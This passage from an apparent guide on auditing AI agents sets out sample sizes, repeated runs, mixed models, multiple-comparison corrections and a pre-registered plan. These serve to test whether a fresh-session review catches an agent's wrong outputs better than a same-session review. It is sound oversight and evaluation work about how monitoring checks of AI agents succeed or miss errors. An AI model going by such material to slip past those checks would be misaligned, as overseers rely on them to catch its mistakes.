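The unpaired comparison requires 770 wrong outputs in total. For an agent that errs on 10% of tasks, that means running about 7,700 tasks, compared with about 2,340 for the paired comparison.

The number of wrong outputs needed depends heavily on how often the two checks disagree. Detecting a 10-point gain takes 108 wrong outputs if the fresh check catches 12% that the other misses and the other catches 2% that the fresh check misses, but 391 if those figures are 30% and 20%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a similar example from video question answering, where a 3.0-point gain from one change was better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from another because the first change altered fewer answers. The auditor should therefore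 estimate the disagreement rate in a pilot.

Online calculators can give half the required sample size. Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and tools do this if the user multiplies their result for an unpaired comparison by one minus the correlation between the paired results. In the running example, this shortcut gives a sample size of about 115 wrong outputs.

### Several runs of each check

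When each check is run only once, some disagreements occur only because a check can give different verdicts on the same output. Running each check several times reduces this noise. For each output, the auditor averages each check's verdicts and subtracts the same-session check's average from the fresh check's average, then tests whether the mean difference across outputs is zero. If the fresh check detects an error in three of three runs and the same-session check detects it in one of three, the difference for that output is 67 percentage points.

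Counting every pair of runs as a separate case in McNemar's test would be wrong, because three runs on 100 outputs still cover only 100 errors.

Miller gives a formula for the number of outputs. With K runs of each check, it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [V + N/K] / g².

V is the variance across outputs in the true difference between the two checks, and N is the variance from inconsistent verdicts, summed over both checks. If the correlation between runs of the same check on the same output is 0.53, as in the earlier examples, V is about 0.06 and N is about 0.23. The costs below assume $20 for each wrong output and $0.50 for each check.

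| Runs of each check per output | Wrong outputs needed | Checks of wrong outputs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 456 | $4,788 |
| 2 | 138 | 552 | $3,036 |
| 3 | 108 | 648 | $2,484 |
| 5 | 84 | 840 | $2,100 |

A second run saves a lot of money and later runs save less.

### A mixed model for tasks with several outputs

Simple averaging treats outputs as independent, but an audit may include several wrong outputs from one source task. A mixed model can allow for this. For one run of a check on one wrong output, let F be 1 if the check is fresh and 0 if it is in the original session. The model is

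log-odds of detection = α + βF + T + O + T′F + O′F.

| Term | What it absorbs |
|---|---|
| α | How readily the same-session check detects a typical error |
| βF | The typical effect of a fresh session, which the auditor wants to test |
| T | Errors from some tasks are easier for both checks to detect |
| O | Some outputs are easier than others from the same task |
| T′F | A fresh session helps more on some tasks than on others |
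| O′F | A fresh session helps more on some outputs than on others |

T, O, T′ and O′ are random effects, and the remaining variation is due to chance differences between identical runs. The auditor fits the same model to the correct outputs to compare false alarms.

*Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a simpler version to compare language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 papers. The only random effect in that version is for the paper each question is about. An audit with only one output per task can also drop T and T′.

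If the fresh session helps on some tasks and not others, leaving out T′ makes the result look more certain than it is. In Kotawala's analysis of a large question set, for example, two models differed by 6.6 points, and most of the gap came from a few subjects. Accounting for this raised the estimated number of questions needed to detect the gap from 432 to 13,621, more than the set contained.

In the running example, the model gives an odds ratio of about 2 for a given output, because errors that only the fresh check detects are twice as common as errors that only the other check detects. Overall, the other check detects 50% of errors and the fresh check detects 60%, so the odds of detection rise only from 1 to 1.5. The auditor should therefore use the fitted model to calculate both detection rates and report the difference in percentage points.

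The result also applies only to the wording that the auditor used for the check. To draw a conclusion about fresh sessions in general, the auditor needs to test several wordings and include random effects for the wording and for how it changes the benefit of a fresh session. More cases can't replace this step. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that adding cases doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompt or judge. In two applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included such choices. Wording mattered little in Messing's safety example, where most of the variation came from the choice of judge.

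If each task has one output, I would use the averages for the main result because they need fewer assumptions and anyone can recalculate them. The mixed model is more useful when the number of outputs varies between tasks.

### How many complete runs to compare

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many times to run two agents through a whole benchmark. If σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score from one run to the next and Δ is the difference to detect, each agent needs

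n = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]² runs.

With σ at 1.5 points, this gives 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

These figures are for 80% power at the 5% level. They assume that scores follow a bell curve and that both agents have the same, known standard deviation. The standard deviation of 1.5 points is the median over 12 combinations of model, software and temperature on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 runs at the lowest observed standard deviation, 0.7 points, and 51 runs at the highest, 1.8 points. The scores in 11 of the 12 combinations were consistent with a bell curve, but this is a weak test with only ten runs per combination.

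The formula also treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so a comparison using it can show that one agent is better on those tasks but not on others like them. Suppose each agent's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between the agents. By Miller's formula, 500 tasks are enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 3.6 points on the wider set of tasks, however often the agents run. This problem is worse in an audit of 100 errors, which usually needs more errors before it needs 36 runs.

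### Choosing a run or a prompt after seeing the results

An auditor who runs a comparison several times and tests only the most favourable run will often find a difference that isn't there. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the highest and lowest scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. *Cross-Context Review* found an apparent advantage for a fresh review over a single same-session review by testing only the first run.

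Choosing a prompt causes a similar problem. If the auditor tries ten wordings for the fresh check and keeps the one that scores best on a set of outputs, that score is partly due to luck. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models wrote programs for playing unfamiliar games and revised them twice using results from five of the games. Average scores rose by 8.4 points on those five games but only 2.8 points on twenty others. The auditor should choose the wording on one set of outputs and test it on another.

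Choosing a measure because it first showed a large effect can also exaggerate that effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first tested seven traits of a model trained on harmful advice, then wrote new questions for two that had clearly changed. One trait fell by about 18 points in the first test but by 12 in the second. The first estimate was imprecise enough to be consistent with 12, but some shrinkage is normal after this kind of selection.

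### Many comparisons and Holm's correction

If ten independent comparisons involve no real differences, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Holm's correction keeps this chance at or below 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With three comparisons, the smallest must be at most 0.05/3 = 0.017, the next at most 0.05/2 = 0.025, and the last at most 0.05. The auditor stops at the first one that fails and treats it and all the later ones as not significant. With p-values of 0.012, 0.020 and 0.30, the first two are significant.

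The correction has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including any left out of the report. Chandrahas applied it to published scores for nine models on a large knowledge test. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. Results for individual questions weren't public, so the comparisons were unpaired. Paired comparisons might have found more of the gaps significant.

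Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of wrong outputs an audit needs. With three comparisons, the 234 needed in the running example could rise to 312. Choosing one main comparison in advance and calling the others exploratory often keeps this number lower.

Testing after every batch and stopping at the first significant result also counts as making many comparisons. Special tests allow an auditor to check the results at any time, but in Kotawala's analysis they roughly doubled the number of cases needed. It is simpler to fix the number of cases in advance and analyze them once at the end.

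### Failed calls and unfair conditions

Suppose the same-session check detects 50 of 100 errors but runs out of space on 20 of the others because their histories are too long. Dropping the failed calls raises its detection rate to 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, which is higher than the 60% of a fresh check that detected 60 out of 100. Dropping those 20 outputs from both checks could also skew the comparison, because long sessions may contain the most difficult errors. The auditor should keep every output and treat failed calls like any other unresolved checks.

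The two checks also need the same model, tools and output limit. Sethi found that one saved experiment had allowed 512 tokens per answer and its baseline only 384, so the cause of the difference in scores was unclear. Extra attempts can also affect the results. In a household game, three methods that used a confidence signal to decide when to replace the model's action solved three tasks that a single attempt had failed. Plain voting among several attempts solved the same three and two more, so the signal may have contributed nothing. If the fresh check gets three attempts and reports any error it finds, the same-session check should get three as well.

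The timing of checks can favour one condition. Kaplan found that the same unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between server instances. An auditor who ran all the same-session checks on Monday and all the fresh ones on Tuesday could mistake a difference like this for an effect of the session. Running all the checks in random order spreads such differences over both conditions. Each same-session check should also start from its own copy of the saved session, so that it doesn't include verdicts from earlier checks.

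### When the test finds no difference

In the opening example, the fresh check's advantage is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 21. A fresh session might therefore make no difference, or it might detect an additional fifth of the errors. "Not significant" means only that the audit couldn't rule out no difference.

Identical results can be just as inconclusive. In one of Sethi's experiments, a single attempt and a more elaborate method had the same outcome in all 90 pairs of games. But the pairs covered only 26 distinct situations, so the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 10.9%.

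To show that two checks are about equally good, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, say 5 points. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5, the auditor can conclude that the checks are equivalent within that limit. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one against each limit, and each has a 5% error rate.

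Showing that two checks have equivalent detection rates takes a large sample. If the true rates are equal and the checks disagree on 30% of errors, an 80% chance of confirming that the rates differ by less than 5 percentage points requires about 1,030 wrong outputs, with each check run once on every output.

### A plan for the running example

Writing the plan before running the checks prevents most of these problems. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing language models for unfairness, fixes its main tests in advance and reports results for smaller groups only with intervals. Its analysis software labels any group with fewer than 25 pairs as an insufficient sample, so nobody can make an exception after seeing an interesting result.

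The plan below compares the original session with a fresh session that contains the user's messages and the finished work. It also includes a fresh session that contains only the work.

| Part of the plan | What the auditor will do |
|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | Run the agent on new tasks, one output per task, until there are 150 natural errors. This takes about 1,500 tasks if the agent errs on 10%. |
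| Correct outputs | Draw 250 at random from the rest. |
| Labels | Finish and freeze all labels before running any check. |
| Prompt | Choose the wording on a separate pilot set, then use it for every condition. |
| Checks | Run each of the three versions three times on every output, which makes 3,600 checks. Use the same model, tools and output limit throughout. |
| Order | Shuffle all 3,600 checks, and start each one from a clean copy of its context. |
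| Failed calls | Retry once, then count the check as a pass if the agent would go on to report success. |
| Main test | Average the three verdicts for each wrong output, take the difference between the two main versions, and calculate a paired t-test and a 95% interval. |
| False alarms | Do the same for the correct outputs. The upper end of the 90% interval must be below +5 points. |
| Other comparisons | Compare the detection rate of the work-only version with the other two, using Holm's correction for these two tests. |
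| Types of error | Report counts and intervals without significance tests. |
| Stopping | Analyse the results once, after all the checks have finished. |

With the variances assumed above, 150 wrong outputs give about 91% power to detect a 10-point gain, which leaves some margin in case the pilot underestimated the noise. The 250 correct outputs give at least 80% power to show that the false-alarm limit is met, if the two versions have equal false-alarm rates and disagree on at most 10% of correct outputs.

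The auditor will recommend the fresh session only if it detects significantly more errors and meets the false-alarm limit. Because both conditions must hold, these two tests don't need Holm's correction. If detection improves but false alarms exceed the limit or remain uncertain, the auditor will compare d′ before recommending anything.

If detection doesn't improve significantly, the auditor will report the interval and call the comparison inconclusive. This audit is too small to show that the two versions detect errors equally well. Its 90% interval would extend about 5 points on either side of the observed difference, so it would fit within ±5 points only if that difference were almost zero.
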